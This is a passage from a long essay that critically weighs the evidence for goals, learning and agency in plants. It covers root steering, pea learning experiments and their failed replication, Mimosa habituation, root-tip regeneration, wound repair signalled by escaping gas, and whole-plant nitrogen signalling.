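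The return took about twice as long as the slide, so a root that had spent ten hours against the barrier needed about twenty to recover. This ratio is rough, because Jin and colleagues grew only three seedlings for each slope and one root left the barrier before reaching its end. If only the root's current tilt mattered, the time spent sliding should not affect the recovery time. Jin's team could reproduce the roots' paths only by giving extra weight to the direction of the slide and letting that weight fade to zero. A chemical that builds up during contact and then slowly breaks down might have this effect.

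The wheat roots showed persistence. They also did better than James's air bubbles, because a root keeps adding length behind its tip, which makes the tip slide along a barrier it is pressing against. But none of the barriers required a detour like the frog's, since the roots only ever had to grow sideways or down. A much better test would be to place a root at the bottom of a cup, where it would have to grow upward to get out.

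Jin and colleagues also mention an older finding by Wilson that maple roots curve back to their original direction after passing an obstacle. Gravity can restore a root's slant but not its compass direction. A root that grew north-east, went round a stone and then turned north-east again would need some other guide, such as a record of its earlier bends.

### Choosing between water and gravity

Roots also bend toward moister soil, which may not lie straight down. This response is called hydrotropism and, unlike the response to gravity, it does not need auxin to move to one side of the root in *Arabidopsis*. Fromm (2019), in *Root Plasticity in the Pursuit of Water*, describes a signal that begins at the root tip when one side is wetter than the other. The protein MIZ1 blocks a pump that normally clears calcium from the cell's fluid, and calcium then rises unevenly across the root. Before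 the root starts to bend, this rise spreads to the zone where cells lengthen. Changing a single amino acid in MIZ1 stops the root from bending toward water.

A root can grow towards water instead of downwards without any part of it comparing the two options. Abscisic acid, a hormone that plants make more of in dry conditions, strengthens the response to water and weakens the response to gravity. Reactive oxygen compounds in the root tip have the opposite effects. Dryness could therefore change how strongly the root responds to each stimulus, and the root would bend according to the sum of the two responses. Fromm lists how roots measure and combine simultaneous stimuli as an open question.

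Whether this is a choice depends on the definition. In *Decision Making in Plants*, Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) say that an organism makes a decision when it selects between courses of action by evaluating them in the light of information, not at random. They argue that bacteria meet this definition when they swim toward food, and that anyone who accepts this should accept it for plants. But a thermostat also selects between two actions by comparing the temperature with a set value, and the definition excludes it only because it is not an organism. A sceptic could accept the comparison with bacteria and conclude that neither bacteria nor plants make decisions.

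A more useful test is whether a plant's response to one factor depends on another in a way that adding up its separate responses cannot explain. Velvetleaf, *Abutilon theophrasti*, passes this test in an experiment that Lee and colleagues describe. A plant growing alone spread its roots widely, whether nutrients were even or patchy. When it had a competitor, it kept its roots away from its neighbour's if nutrients were even, but was more likely to grow into the shared area if they were patchy.

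Patchiness made no difference to the solitary plants. If the effects of nutrients and neighbours just added together, plants with a competitor would also have had the same root pattern in both kinds of soil. They did not, so the nutrients must have changed how the plants responded to the neighbour. One signal that changes the plant's sensitivity to another would be enough to produce this.

Gruntman and colleagues (2017) looked for a similar effect above ground in the creeping plant *Potentilla reptans*. They simulated neighbours that were short or tall, and dense or sparse. The plants grew tallest among short, dense neighbours, which they might be able to outgrow. Among tall, dense ones they grew leaves with more area for their weight, which helps in shade. Among tall, sparse ones they tended to spread sideways, although this result was weaker. Each response suits its setting, but the plants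 could produce all three without comparing their likely results. The amount and direction of light could each control different parts of growth, in combinations that natural selection had favoured.

### Peas and risk

Dener and colleagues (2016) gave pea plants a choice that looks more like gambling. Lee and colleagues report that the researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average supply of nutrients. The supply was constant in one pot and varied in the other. When the average was too low for the plants' needs, they grew more roots in the variable pot. When it was high enough, they grew more in the constant one.

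Risk sensitivity theory, which biologists developed for foraging animals, predicts this switch. An animal should gamble on a bigger meal if it would starve on the average one, and avoid the risk otherwise.

A root could show the same pattern without responding to risk if its growth follows an S-shaped curve as the local nutrient supply increases. Many biological responses have this shape. In an invented example, a root grows 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 millimetres a day at nutrient levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

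| Average nutrient level | Growth in the constant pot | Growth in the variable pot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm a day | 2 mm a day (average of 0 and 4, at levels 0 and 2) |
| 3 | 7 mm a day | 6 mm a day (average of 4 and 8, at levels 2 and 4) |

The roots do better in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and in the constant pot when they are plentiful. Each root tip responds only to its own surroundings, and no part of the plant has to detect the average or the amount of variation.

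An experimenter could separate the two explanations by feeding the plant through a third group of roots while leaving the two test pots unchanged. If the peas respond to the whole plant's needs, the extra food should make them switch from the variable pot to the constant one. If each root follows a fixed response curve for local conditions, the peas should still prefer the variable pot.

### Preparing for what comes next

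Plants do some things ahead of time. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, cite Bünning's classic demonstration that leaves with a daily rise and fall keep moving this way in constant darkness. An internal clock drives the movement, and light and temperature keep the clock in step with the environment. The clock lets a plant prepare for dawn before the light arrives, but this preparation alone is not evidence of foresight.

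Umberto Castiello's group at the University of Padova makes a much stronger claim about climbing peas. A young pea shoot swings round in wide loops, a movement called circumnutation, until its tendrils touch something to climb. The group argues that the plant detects a support before touching it and plans its approach to suit the support's thickness. *Motor cognition in plants* (Bonato, Castiello and colleagues, 2024) reviews the studies behind this claim, which are all the group's own.

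In the first study, Guerra and colleagues (2019) grew peas beside a thin support, a thick one, a flat picture of a support, or nothing. Infrared cameras filmed each plant, and software tracked the tips of its tendrils in three dimensions. Plants with a real support turned toward it, and they moved faster and spread their tendrils wider when it was thin. Plants with a picture or nothing kept circling until they fell over.

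The group compares these movements to a person reaching for a cup. The comparison is imperfect because people open their hands wider for larger objects, and the peas did the reverse. A pole also stays still, so reaching it does not require the kind of prediction that Rosenblueth and colleagues saw in a cat chasing a mouse. The peas would instead have to adjust their movement to the pole's thickness before their tendrils touched it.

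Later experiments suggest how they might do this. When the researchers raised the support so that it no longer reached into the soil, the plants could not find it and did not adjust to its thickness. The shoot is therefore unlikely to detect the support from its shade or reflected light, because both would still have been there. The roots probably sense the underground part of the support.

The group then used supports whose thickness changed at the surface of the soil. When the support was thin below ground and thick above, the peas moved as they did toward a thin support, which fits the idea that the roots set the movement. If so, peas given a support that was thick below ground and thin above should have moved as they did toward a thick one, but their approach did not differ from that toward an ordinary thin support. Bonato and colleagues reply that a movement prepared for a thick support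 also works for a thin one. That may be so, but it does not explain why the movement looked like the one toward a thin support.

The results do not show that the peas plan. A root touching a thick post might send the shoot a signal that slows it down for as long as the contact lasts. The shoot would then approach slowly from the start without preparing. The group also found that the peas made more small corrections near a thick support, and suggests that the plants adjust their movements as they go. Continuous sensing would explain this at least as well as planning. A slow approach also leaves more time for corrections, so making more of them need not mean the peas are moving more carefully.

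Swapping the underground part of the support while the shoot is approaching would help distinguish these explanations. If the plant had already planned its movement, the shoot should continue that movement for a while after the swap. If the roots continuously control the shoot's speed, the shoot should speed up or slow down as soon as a new signal could reach it.

Bonato and colleagues go further and attribute intentions to the peas, including social ones. When two plants shared a pot with one support, the plant that grasped it had moved faster, and the other turned away. The researchers call these plants the winner and the loser, but they assigned the labels according to which plant reached the support, and the faster of two plants will usually arrive first. Guerra, Castiello and colleagues (2025) report in *Asymmetrical distribution of supports affect Pea Plants movement and shape* that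 peas can also distinguish more supports from fewer.

The review gives no sample sizes, and a result from a laboratory with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence than another from Padova. Near the end, Bonato and colleagues themselves offer a more modest explanation, in which contact with the surroundings disturbs the plant's internal balance and the plant's movements restore it. This would make the peas more like a thermostat than a person reaching for a cup. Their movements would look planned to an observer, although the plant would contain no representation of the support.

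### Learning to ignore a fall

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a repeated, harmless stimulus. *Mimosa pudica* is convenient for testing this because its leaves fold within a second or two of a touch or a jolt. In 2014, the biologist Monica Gagliano and her colleagues repeatedly dropped potted mimosas from six inches, as Discover's *Garden Greenery is Brainier Than You Think* recounts. The leaves folded at first and later stayed open. Vishton and Bartosh report that the change lasted several days.

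The leaves might have stopped folding because the cells that move them were exhausted. To test this, Gagliano's team shook some of the plants that no longer responded to drops, and their leaves folded again. This is the right kind of check, but it rules out exhaustion only if a shake is no stronger than a drop, because exhausted cells might still respond to a stronger stimulus.

Exhaustion would not easily explain an effect that lasted for days. A sensor that loses sensitivity with each drop and recovers slowly would explain it, and so would a chemical that builds up and inhibits folding. Either would be a memory in the weak sense that the plant's past changes its present response. The fading trace in the wheat roots is also a memory in this sense.

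### Pavlov's peas

Associative learning is more demanding. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a metronome because food had regularly followed it. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tried to train pea seedlings in the same way, using blue light in place of food and the breeze from a small fan in place of the metronome.

Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, the fan blew alone for an hour, then the fan and the light ran for half an hour, then the light shone alone for another half hour. The light and fan were always in the same arm of the Y for some seedlings and always in opposite arms for the others. The researchers kept changing which arm had the light, so only the fan's position indicated where the light would appear next.

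On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, the light stayed off. All 19 seedlings left without the fan grew into the arm where the light had last shone. The other 26 had the fan, placed so that, based on their training, light was due in the opposite arm. Of the seedlings trained with the light and fan in the same arm, 62% grew toward the fan, while 69% of those trained with them in opposite arms grew away from it.

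The design rules out simple attraction to wind or repulsion by it, because either would have made both groups respond to the fan in the same way. It does not rule out the possibility that wind disturbs the seedlings' growth toward light, so that they enter either arm at random. With 13 seedlings in each group, the percentages mean that 17 out of 26 grew into the arm where the fan predicted light. If seedlings entered the arms at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The strength of the result therefore comes from the contrast with the undisturbed seedlings, all of which followed the light.

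A second experiment by Gagliano and colleagues gives some further support to the idea that peas can learn. Most seedlings trained during their daytime again grew toward the fan, but only 20% of those trained during their night did. Most of the night group grew toward where they had last received light, even though the fan was blowing. If wind always made growth random, the share growing toward the fan should have been closer to 50%. Gagliano and colleagues conclude that peas learn this way only during the day.

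### The failed replication

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with many more plants. An observer who took no other part in the work scored the seedlings in random order, without knowing how Markel had treated them. In the original study, the people who ran the experiment also scored the seedlings.

| | Gagliano and colleagues, first experiment | Markel |
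|---|---|---|
| Trained seedlings tested with the fan | 26 | 103 |
| Trained seedlings left undisturbed | 19 | 100 |
| Growth of undisturbed seedlings | All toward the last light | Slightly more toward the last light than away |
| Difference made by the fan | Significant in both groups | Not significant in either group |

These figures exclude about 40% of Markel's seedlings, which had grown too fast or too slowly to make their turn on the day of the test. Markel also used a different variety of pea because the original was not available.

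The third row of the table matters most because Markel's undisturbed seedlings hardly followed the light, which left little for the fan to overcome. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, argued that this made the test unsuitable. Pavlov could not have trained dogs that did not salivate at food. They suggested that Markel had put the tubes too close together in a small chamber, so that stray light reached the seedlings from several directions.

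In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), Markel answered that each seedling got nearly all its light from the lamp in its own tube. Markel also thought the original result was the surprising one. Experiments on growth toward light usually last from three hours to a whole day, with light from the side, and *Arabidopsis* seedlings have barely begun to bend after one hour. In the Y-shaped tubes, the light came mostly from above, for an hour at a time, and from alternating arms. Yet every undisturbed seedling in the first experiment reportedly grew toward where the last light had been, many hours after it went off.

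Markel's experiment is weak evidence that peas cannot learn, as Markel accepts, because it did not reproduce the response to light on which the training depends. But the original claim depends on the same response. If the undisturbed seedlings had split 14 to 5 instead of 19 to 0, the fan would have made far less difference. Nobody can test learning properly until another laboratory gets peas to follow the last light reliably.

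### Later attempts

At least one other laboratory, the University of Murcia's MINT Lab, has worked on replicating the pea experiment, and its researchers are sympathetic to plant cognition. The abstract of their paper *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems that anyone repeating the experiment has to solve, from germinating the seeds to building the apparatus, but reports no successful replication. The replication database kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, records one attempt, Markel's, and classes it as failed.

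Researchers have tried to condition plants since the 1960s, with mixed results. According to *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, a review by Adelman found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

Two recent studies avoid the Y-shaped tube. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) reports an experiment that exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and drought together. Five days later, ultrasound alone produced the same response in the plants' genes as drought did. Stress can make a plant more reactive in general, so this response shows association only if plants that experienced drought and ultrasound at separate times do not respond in the same way. The study measured gene activity, not behaviour, so it does not show that a plant can use an association to reach a goal.

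Vishton and Bartosh tested whether mimosas can count. They kept the plants in a dark tent and repeated a three-day cycle, with lights on for 12 hours on each of the first two days and no light on the third. A camera recorded how much the plants moved. After about 15 days, the plants moved more in the early hours before a day with light than before the dark day, although it was dark both times. Vishton and Bartosh then shortened the days to 20 hours to check whether the plants were just following a 72-hour rhythm. They report that the plants adjusted at once.

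The statistics for the 20-hour days do not support this. The plants moved slightly less before the dark day, but a difference of that size would occur by chance about four times in ten. When the researchers varied the length of the day at random, the pattern appeared for days of 12 to 24 hours and reversed for shorter and longer ones. They suggest that plants can count only events of a certain length, but they chose the 12-to-24-hour range after seeing the results.

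A plant could also produce the pattern without counting. The dark day came after two days with light, whereas each of the other days came after one day with light and one without. A substance that builds up in light and falls in darkness would therefore peak just before the dark day, and it could reduce movement. Vishton and Bartosh object that this effect would not take 15 days to appear. But the plants were also getting older, and the study had no second group on a different schedule to show the effect of age alone. Vishton and Bartosh agree that someone should repeat the study with more controls. A good start would be a group that got the same numbers of light and dark days in random order, so that it had no pattern to learn.

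## Is self-repair in plants goal-directed?

Levin's best evidence for stored goals comes from animals that rebuild lost parts. Plants also rebuild lost parts, and researchers can watch individual root cells do it under a microscope. Repair is goal-directed in the sense used here if the tissue returns to a particular form after different injuries, can reach that form by different routes, and stops once it is restored. Stopping matters because growth that started at a wound and continued until its supplies ran out could also fill a gap.

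### Replacing single cells

A young root consists of tubes of cells, one inside another, around a central core. From the outside in, the tubes are the epidermis, cortex, endodermis and pericycle. Near the tip, the root cap adds another layer outside the epidermis. Cells in each tube usually divide crosswise, which makes the tube longer.

Marhava, Hoermayer and colleagues (2019), in *Re-activation of Stem Cell Pathways for Pattern Restoration in Plant Wound Healing*, killed chosen cells in *Arabidopsis* roots with a laser and filmed their neighbours. Animal cells can crawl into a wound, but rigid walls hold plant cells in place, so a neighbour has to fill the gap by dividing. The neighbour on the inner side nearly always did this, dividing lengthwise instead of crosswise. The daughter cell nearer the gap then changed type. When an epidermal cell died, for example, the cortex cell beneath it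 divided, and about 24 hours after the injury the outer daughter began to switch on a gene typical of epidermis.

When the laser killed two or three cells in adjacent layers, the nearest living cell on the inner side kept dividing until it had replaced them all. Accidental wounds and a drug that kills root cells at random set off the same lengthwise divisions. The repair therefore restores the same arrangement after different injuries and stops when no gap remains.

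A simple rule could produce this result. Each cell would divide lengthwise as long as its outer neighbour was dead, and each new cell would take the type that fitted its position. No cell would need information about the whole root. The repair could still be goal-directed, since a thermostat has the goal of keeping a set temperature and also responds only to the temperature where it hangs.

The rule does require some signal of position. In fewer than 10% of cases, a neighbour on the outer side of the wound also divided, but its daughters did not change type. Marhava and colleagues infer that the signal travels outward from the inner tissues, but they could not identify it for most cell types.

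There is also some evidence that the root can replace cells by different routes. The dividing cells switch on genes that normally work only in the root's stem cells. Mutants without these genes made far fewer replacements of the affected cell types, but they still made some, so the root must have another, slower way to replace them.

The ability to make replacements declines with distance from the tip. Epidermal cells lost it about 150 micrometres from the stem cells, cortex cells at 190 and endodermal cells at 220. The decline matches levels of PLETHORA proteins, which help to keep cells dividing and become scarcer further from the tip. Raising the level of one of these proteins an hour before the injury led cells 275 to 400 micrometres away to divide lengthwise in about 70% of cases, compared with none without the treatment.

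### Regrowing a root tip

A root can also replace its whole tip after a cut. The cut removes the cap, which contains the gravity-sensing statoliths, and the stem-cell niche, a small group of cells that supplies every layer of the root. *Pars Pro Toto*, a review of plant regeneration, reports that a new tip forms within three to four days. The table follows García‐Gómez and ten Tusscher (2024), *Multi‐scale mechanisms driving root regeneration*, which draws mainly on experiments by Sena and colleagues (2009) and Efroni and colleagues (2016).

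| Time after the cut | What happens in the stump |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | About 10% of the cells sampled from the core show gene activity like that of the columella, the gravity-sensing part of the cap |
| 8 hours | Production of PLETHORA proteins has restarted, if enough of them remained |
| 16 hours | More core cells have switched to columella, and others to the outer layers |
| 24 hours | One of the PIN proteins that carry auxin is back in the core and columella |
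| 48 hours | Two other PIN proteins have regained their normal pattern, and 55% of stumps bend toward gravity |
| 72 hours | 89% of stumps bend toward gravity |

The bending is a useful measure of success because it shows that the new tip functions, in addition to looking roughly right. Sena and colleagues also cut the tips off mutant roots that cannot maintain a stem-cell niche, and those roots rebuilt the lost tissues too. The niche therefore cannot be directing the repair, although a root needs one to keep growing indefinitely.

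Efroni and colleagues found that a root stump rebuilds its tip much as an embryo makes its first one. Responses to auxin and to cytokinin, another plant hormone, overlap in the stump at first. After about 12 hours they separate, with auxin responses at the end and cytokinin responses further back, much as they do in the embryo. Adding either hormone upset this separation and disturbed the new pattern.

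A root stump regrows its tip from whatever cells the cut has left, whereas an embryo starts from a particular cell in a particular place. This difference counts against the sceptical view that the root is only repeating an old programme. Efroni's team traced which cells produced which parts of the new tip. After a cut close to the tip, cells from the pericycle formed new endodermis and cortex. After a higher cut, they also formed epidermis and root cap. The same tissues can therefore come from different cells, which is plasticity in Nagel's sense.

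However, the end state is only approximately the same. García‐Gómez and ten Tusscher note that tissue patterns vary far more in regenerating tips than in intact roots. This variation would matter if the goal were an exact arrangement of cells, but much less if the goal were a tip that could grow and sense gravity.

### When a root does not regrow its tip

The higher the cut on a root, the less often the tip grows back. If the cut removes most of the dividing cells, the stump matures into ordinary root tissue, and new side roots form near the cut end.

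A chemical threshold explains much of what García‐Gómez and ten Tusscher describe as a root's decision whether to regenerate. PLETHORA proteins promote their own production. A low cut leaves enough of them for their level to recover, while a high cut leaves too few and the level keeps falling. Raising the level for two hours before the cut allowed roots to regenerate from higher cuts, but raising it for longer made even low cuts heal badly.

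Supplying auxin enabled some roots with high cuts to regrow their tips, but fewer than half as many as after a low cut. In Heylighen's terms, the intact tip is an attractor, and the height of the cut helps determine whether the root is still in its basin of attraction.

The new side roots can also restore growth by replacing the lost tip with several others. This counts as reaching a goal by other means if the goal belongs to the plant, but as failing to reach it if the goal belongs to the root tip.

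### A signal that repair is complete

Older parts of many roots have an outer barrier, the periderm, whose corky surface keeps water in and microbes out. *Plants monitor the integrity of their barrier by sensing gas diffusion* (Iida, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) explained how *Arabidopsis* roots detect a hole in it. An intact barrier traps ethylene, a gaseous plant hormone, and keeps out oxygen, which the living cells inside use up. A cut lets ethylene out and oxygen in.

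After such a cut, genes typical of cork became active within a day. Cells at the wound were dividing by the second day, and a new corky layer had formed by the fourth. To test whether the layer worked, the researchers soaked roots in a chemical that turns blue inside certain cells. Much less of it got through the wound on day four than on day two.

They then sealed fresh wounds with lanolin, a wax from sheep's wool. The root was still cut and had no new cork, but the gas could no longer escape. Most of the cork genes stayed inactive, and no continuous corky layer formed. Extra ethylene or a low-oxygen atmosphere also impaired repair. Sealing the wound was like keeping the heating off in a cold room by warming the thermostat's sensor by hand.

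This is the clearest evidence of feedback in plant repair, because the experiments changed the signal without mending the damage. They also show that the root regulates its internal gases. It rebuilds the cork because cork normally returns those gases to their usual levels.

The evidence about what stops repair is a little weaker. Ethylene and oxygen responses return to normal when the barrier is complete, and the University of Oxford's *Gas leakage triggers wound healing in plants* describes this as the signal for repair to stop. A direct test would be to keep the gases leaking through a finished barrier and see whether the root continues to add cork.

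Other wound signals seem to control whether repair starts and how strongly. *Unlocking plant regeneration capacity*, a recent review, reports that tomato plants unable to make a small protein fragment called REF1 are poor at growing new shoots from wounded tissue. Adding REF1 corrects this, and in normal plants larger doses produce more regrowth. *Peptide hormones in shaping root system architecture and environmental adaptation* describes a similar role for another fragment, RGF1, in regrowing root tips. Neither result shows that the signal specifies which part is missing.

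### Side buds, cuttings and callus

When a gardener cuts off the top of a plant, buds lower on the stem begin to grow. The growing tip normally supplies auxin, which indirectly helps keep these buds dormant. In many species, putting auxin on the cut stump keeps them dormant even though the tip is gone. As with the lanolin, supplying the usual signal prevents the repair.

When a plant loses its leading shoot, several buds may start growing at once, so it can end up with more leading shoots than before. But in many conifers, several branches bend upward after the leading shoot dies, and one eventually takes over. This looks more like a return to a fixed form, because a branch that would otherwise have stayed at the side restores the tree's single leader. Competition between branches could produce the same result without anything in the tree representing a single leader as the target.

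A shoot with a damaged tip does not always regrow the original number of tips. *Plant in situ tissue regeneration* describes experiments on white lupin from the 1950s, in which cutting the middle of the tip caused new tips to form on both sides of the wound. These gradually replaced the original and produced new shoots. A gentler injury can leave the number unchanged. When researchers used a laser to destroy only the stem cells at the centre of a shoot tip, surrounding cells formed a new centre. *The never-ending story* reports that within a day, cells at the edge had begun to switch on a gene typical of the centre.

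The lupin rebuilt the structure of a shoot tip in two places, so the repair evidently did not keep the number of tips at one. At least in this case, this is good evidence that the goal is a local pattern rather than a target form for the whole plant.

Cuttings replace a whole missing organ. In detached *Arabidopsis* leaves, new working roots take about six to seven days to form, according to Biotech Spain's *The amazing regenerative plasticity of plants*. *Spatial transcriptome analysis reveals de novo regeneration of poplar roots* describes the general sequence in cuttings. The wound triggers a burst of jasmonic acid, a hormone also involved in defence, which leads the tissue to make auxin. The auxin collects near the wound and turns cells there into the beginnings of roots.

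A cutting grows the roots it lacks, but it does not necessarily detect that they are missing. The wound and the auxin that collects above it could be enough to trigger root growth. An experimenter could test this by wounding a stem in the same way with its roots still attached, and matching the amount of auxin at the wound to that in a cutting. If new roots formed as often as they do in cuttings, the absence of roots would not be part of the signal.

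Growers can also raise whole plants from callus, a mass of dividing cells that forms when they keep a piece of tissue in an auxin-rich medium. They then change the ratio of cytokinin to auxin to make the callus form shoots, roots or embryo-like structures. García‐Gómez and ten Tusscher point out that callus first passes through a stage resembling a root meristem, whatever tissue it came from and whatever it will become. Although the grower selects the organ, the cells arrange its parts. But since the same callus can form a root or a shoot, it has no single form that it always returns to.

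These abilities differ greatly between species. Mosses and liverworts can rebuild a whole body without added hormones, while cereals and woody plants often resist tissue culture, as *Natural Variation in Plant Pluripotency and Regeneration* explains. A result from *Arabidopsis* or lupin is therefore a poor guide to what an oak would do.

### What could the goal be?

A plant with no fixed number of parts might still regulate the local pattern of a tissue, the ratio of root to shoot, or its survival.

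Trewavas interprets the larger roots and smaller shoots of *Polygonum* seedlings in dry soil as an adaptive response to lack of water. The difference might equally show that the root-to-shoot ratio has a set point, which dry soil changes. An experimenter could test this by removing half the roots from some plants and half the shoots from others, then seeing whether both groups return to the ratio found in intact plants of the same size. Size has to match because the ratio can change as a plant grows.

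Even if both groups returned to the old ratio, the plants might not be regulating it directly. Roots supply shoots with water and nutrients, and shoots supply roots with sugar. If root loss leaves the shoot short of nutrients, the shoot will grow more slowly and more sugar will be left for the roots. The old ratio could return simply because roots and shoots limit each other's growth.

A further experiment would help distinguish the candidates. The experimenter would remove half the roots, then give the remaining ones enough water and nutrients to keep the shoot's supply normal.

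| Proposed goal | What the well-fed plant should do |
|---|---|
| Local tissue pattern | Repair the cut ends as an unfed plant would, with no wider shift in growth |
| Ratio of root to shoot | Favour root growth until the ratio returns, despite the feeding |
| Survival | Rebuild only as many roots as it needs to stay alive in those conditions |

The survival row is the hardest to test. If a plant rebuilds more roots than it needs, a researcher can always say that the extra roots protect it against drought. To make survival a testable hypothesis, the researcher has to work out in advance which response would give the plant the best chance of surviving, and create a situation where that differs from its usual response.

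Some parasites benefit from a plant's response to damage. García‐Gómez and ten Tusscher describe nematode worms that damage root meristems and so switch on ERF115, a gene that normally promotes repair. The gene's activity then helps to form a swelling called a gall, which the worms need to reproduce, and the root does not regenerate.

This is evidence that the root does not directly track its own chances of survival. It does not show that the plant has no goals, because any feedback system can do the wrong thing when its sensor is misled. Natural selection can explain why the repair signals usually help the plant, even if survival is not a state that the plant detects and corrects toward.

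The same explanation can account for the balance between repair and defence. Severe damage raises defence hormone levels, which suppresses regeneration and favours sealing off the tissue. This shift is probably useful when microbes are about to enter, but a response to hormone levels is enough to produce it.

Of the three, the local pattern has the best support. After cells are killed, root tips are lost or shoot tips are damaged, plants restore recognisable structures, often from cells that would normally have become something else. The periderm complicates this answer, because there the plant regulates a gas level and rebuilds the structure to restore that level. A similar signal may drive repair in other cases where the goal currently appears to be a shape.

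### Plants and animals that rebuild themselves

*Competence and regulatory interactions during regeneration in plants* compares the regrowth of salamander limbs and zebrafish fins with that of root tips, bark and young leaves. A root tip does not compare neatly with a limb, because it regains its internal pattern and then keeps growing, so the root has no final length at which regeneration is complete.

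A leaf is a better match because it normally stops growing at a fairly definite size and shape. Researchers could cut different amounts from young leaves of the same age and compare the adult leaves with intact ones. If leaves that lost a tenth of their length ended up the same shape as leaves that lost a third, that would be stronger evidence of a target form than a regrown root tip. Young leaves can replace lost parts, but that alone does not show that different injuries lead to the same final shape.

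Levin argues that signals can change the set point of a tissue with feedback, as in the flatworms that kept regrowing two heads after a brief drug treatment altered their voltage pattern. García‐Gómez and ten Tusscher report that 30 minutes in a weak electric field made roots more likely to regrow a normal tip after a high cut. But the field did not give the root a different form to rebuild.

Plants can keep an altered form without any change to their DNA sequence. A cutting from a side branch of a Norfolk Island pine takes root but keeps growing sideways, sometimes for many years, while a cutting from the leading shoot grows upright. The two cuttings have the same genes, and the difference comes from the branch's earlier development, so the sideways growth is not a newly induced form.

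Oil palms offer a closer parallel to the flatworm case. Some palms grown from tissue culture produce deformed "mantled" fruit, which yield little oil. In 2015, Ong-Abdullah and colleagues traced this to the loss of chemical marks that affect how the palm uses one of its genes. Tissue culture had caused a lasting change in form without changing the DNA sequence. Unlike in the flatworms, the change was accidental and affected only some of the palms, and it appears in fruit that the plant makes repeatedly, not in a body that it rebuilds after injury.

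In an experiment closer to the flatworm one, researchers would use a brief treatment to make a young leaf or root tip regrow in an unusual but predictable form. They would then cut the new part again, without further treatment, to see whether the unusual form grew back.

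## Which part of a plant is the agent, and how high does it rank?

The lupins that grew two shoot tips in place of one rebuilt a local pattern without restoring the form of the whole plant, so a goal of one tip may not be a goal of the whole plant. By Levin's standard, the whole counts as an agent only if it has goals too large for any of its parts. To apply this standard to a plant, a researcher has to find out what each part senses, what state it keeps steady, and what goes wrong after cutting its connections to the rest.

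Which part of a plant is the agent depends on the goal. The root tip is the agent that steers the root, while the plant as a whole seems to be the agent that regulates its supply of nitrogen and water.

### Cells that sense but cannot steer

Each gravity-sensing cell in the root cap responds to its own tilt but cannot correct it, because rigid walls hold the cell in place. The cell can, however, keep its own chemistry steady. For example, a pump keeps the calcium level in its fluid low.

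Bizet, Pereda-Loth and colleagues (2018), in *Both gravistimulation onset and removal trigger an increase of cytoplasmic free calcium*, measured calcium in the roots of rapeseed seedlings on the International Space Station. Some seedlings grew weightless, and others grew on a centrifuge that simulated Earth's gravity. After 40 hours, the gravity-sensing cells of both groups had about the same density of calcium deposits, 9 to 10 per standard area. Previously weightless cells had 44 after ten minutes on the centrifuge, and cells grown on the centrifuge had 17 ten minutes after it stopped.

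Cells that keep calcium near a fixed level, and let it rise briefly when gravity changes, would produce this pattern. The evidence is weak because Bizet and colleagues counted deposits in only 8 to 14 cells per group. The method also kills the cells, so they could not watch calcium rise and fall in a single cell.

Other researchers have used a laser to kill chosen cells in the root cap, and Roychoudhry and colleagues summarise the results. The sensing cells form three layers, and killing the two furthest from the tip of the cap impaired bending the most. Killing the third slowed the bending but did not increase how long the root had to be tilted before it responded. Killing columns of cells down the centre did not abolish bending as removing whole layers did. So the layers have different jobs, but no single column of cells controls the bending.

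Removing a part can also change what the remaining parts do. Plants that lack one of the PIN proteins often make other PIN proteins in places where those are normally absent. Removal experiments therefore show what a root can do without a part, but not necessarily what that part does in an intact root.

### Is there a brain in the root tip?

The root tip has a division of labour like that of Levin's lever-pressing rat. Cells in the cap sense when the root is tilted, and cells further back bend it. Neither group could maintain the root's direction alone. A root that loses its cap keeps growing but can't steer until it grows a new cap.

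The tip is necessary for a normal response to gravity, but this is not enough to establish the Darwins' suggestion that it is a brain. Cutting the wire to a thermostat's sensor also stops the heating from working properly, although the sensor is not a brain.

It is less clear that the root needs its tip to find water. Fromm describes two groups that disagree. Dietrich and colleagues removed root tips and concluded that roots could bend toward water without them. Shkolnik and colleagues found that the root cannot bend toward water without the calcium signal that spreads from its tip. If Dietrich's group is right, the tip does not control all of the root's steering.

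Roots also make some adjustments on one side only. When one side touches water and the other touches air, new branches form on the wet side. A protein called ARF7, which switches on a gene for branching, is present all around the root. On the dry side, cells attach a small tag that stops the protein from working. Each side can therefore respond to its own surroundings without a signal from the tip.

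Fromm thinks that no single cell decides for a whole organ, and that decisions emerge from the combined states of many cells. This is compatible with agency. Lee and colleagues give the example of the medicinal leech, which has 21clusters of nerve cells along its body that together choose between swimming and crawling, with no single cluster making the choice.

The evidence favours distributed control rather than a root brain. An orderly root system does not show that the whole plant has a goal, because a thousand root tips would also produce one if each held its own angle and did not respond to the others. To show a whole-plant goal, researchers need evidence that what happens in one part changes what another part does, and that the change helps to hold some state steady.

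### What the whole plant holds steady

A split-root experiment, like the one on peas and risk, is a good way to look for this. The researcher changes the conditions in one pot and watches the roots in the other.

In 2014, Ryo Tabata and colleagues used this method to study nitrogen in *Arabidopsis*. When the roots on one side ran short of nitrogen, those on the other side took up more. The starved roots released small protein fragments that travelled up to the shoot, where receptors detected them. Plants without a working pathway grew poorly and showed signs of nitrogen deficiency.

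This is the best evidence that a plant has a goal as a whole. Roots that aren't short of nitrogen respond to a shortage in other roots, and the signal between them passes through the shoot. The mutants show what happens when the parts stop communicating while still physically connected. The evidence doesn't show that the plant keeps its nitrogen at a precise level, since a response that only reduced the shortage would look the same.

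A second example is CLE25, a protein fragment that Fromm describes. It travels from dry roots to the leaves and increases their production of abscisic acid, which closes the pores through which leaves lose water. Plants use these pores to keep the water status of their leaves steady, and CLE25 lets the leaves respond to a water shortage that begins in the soil.

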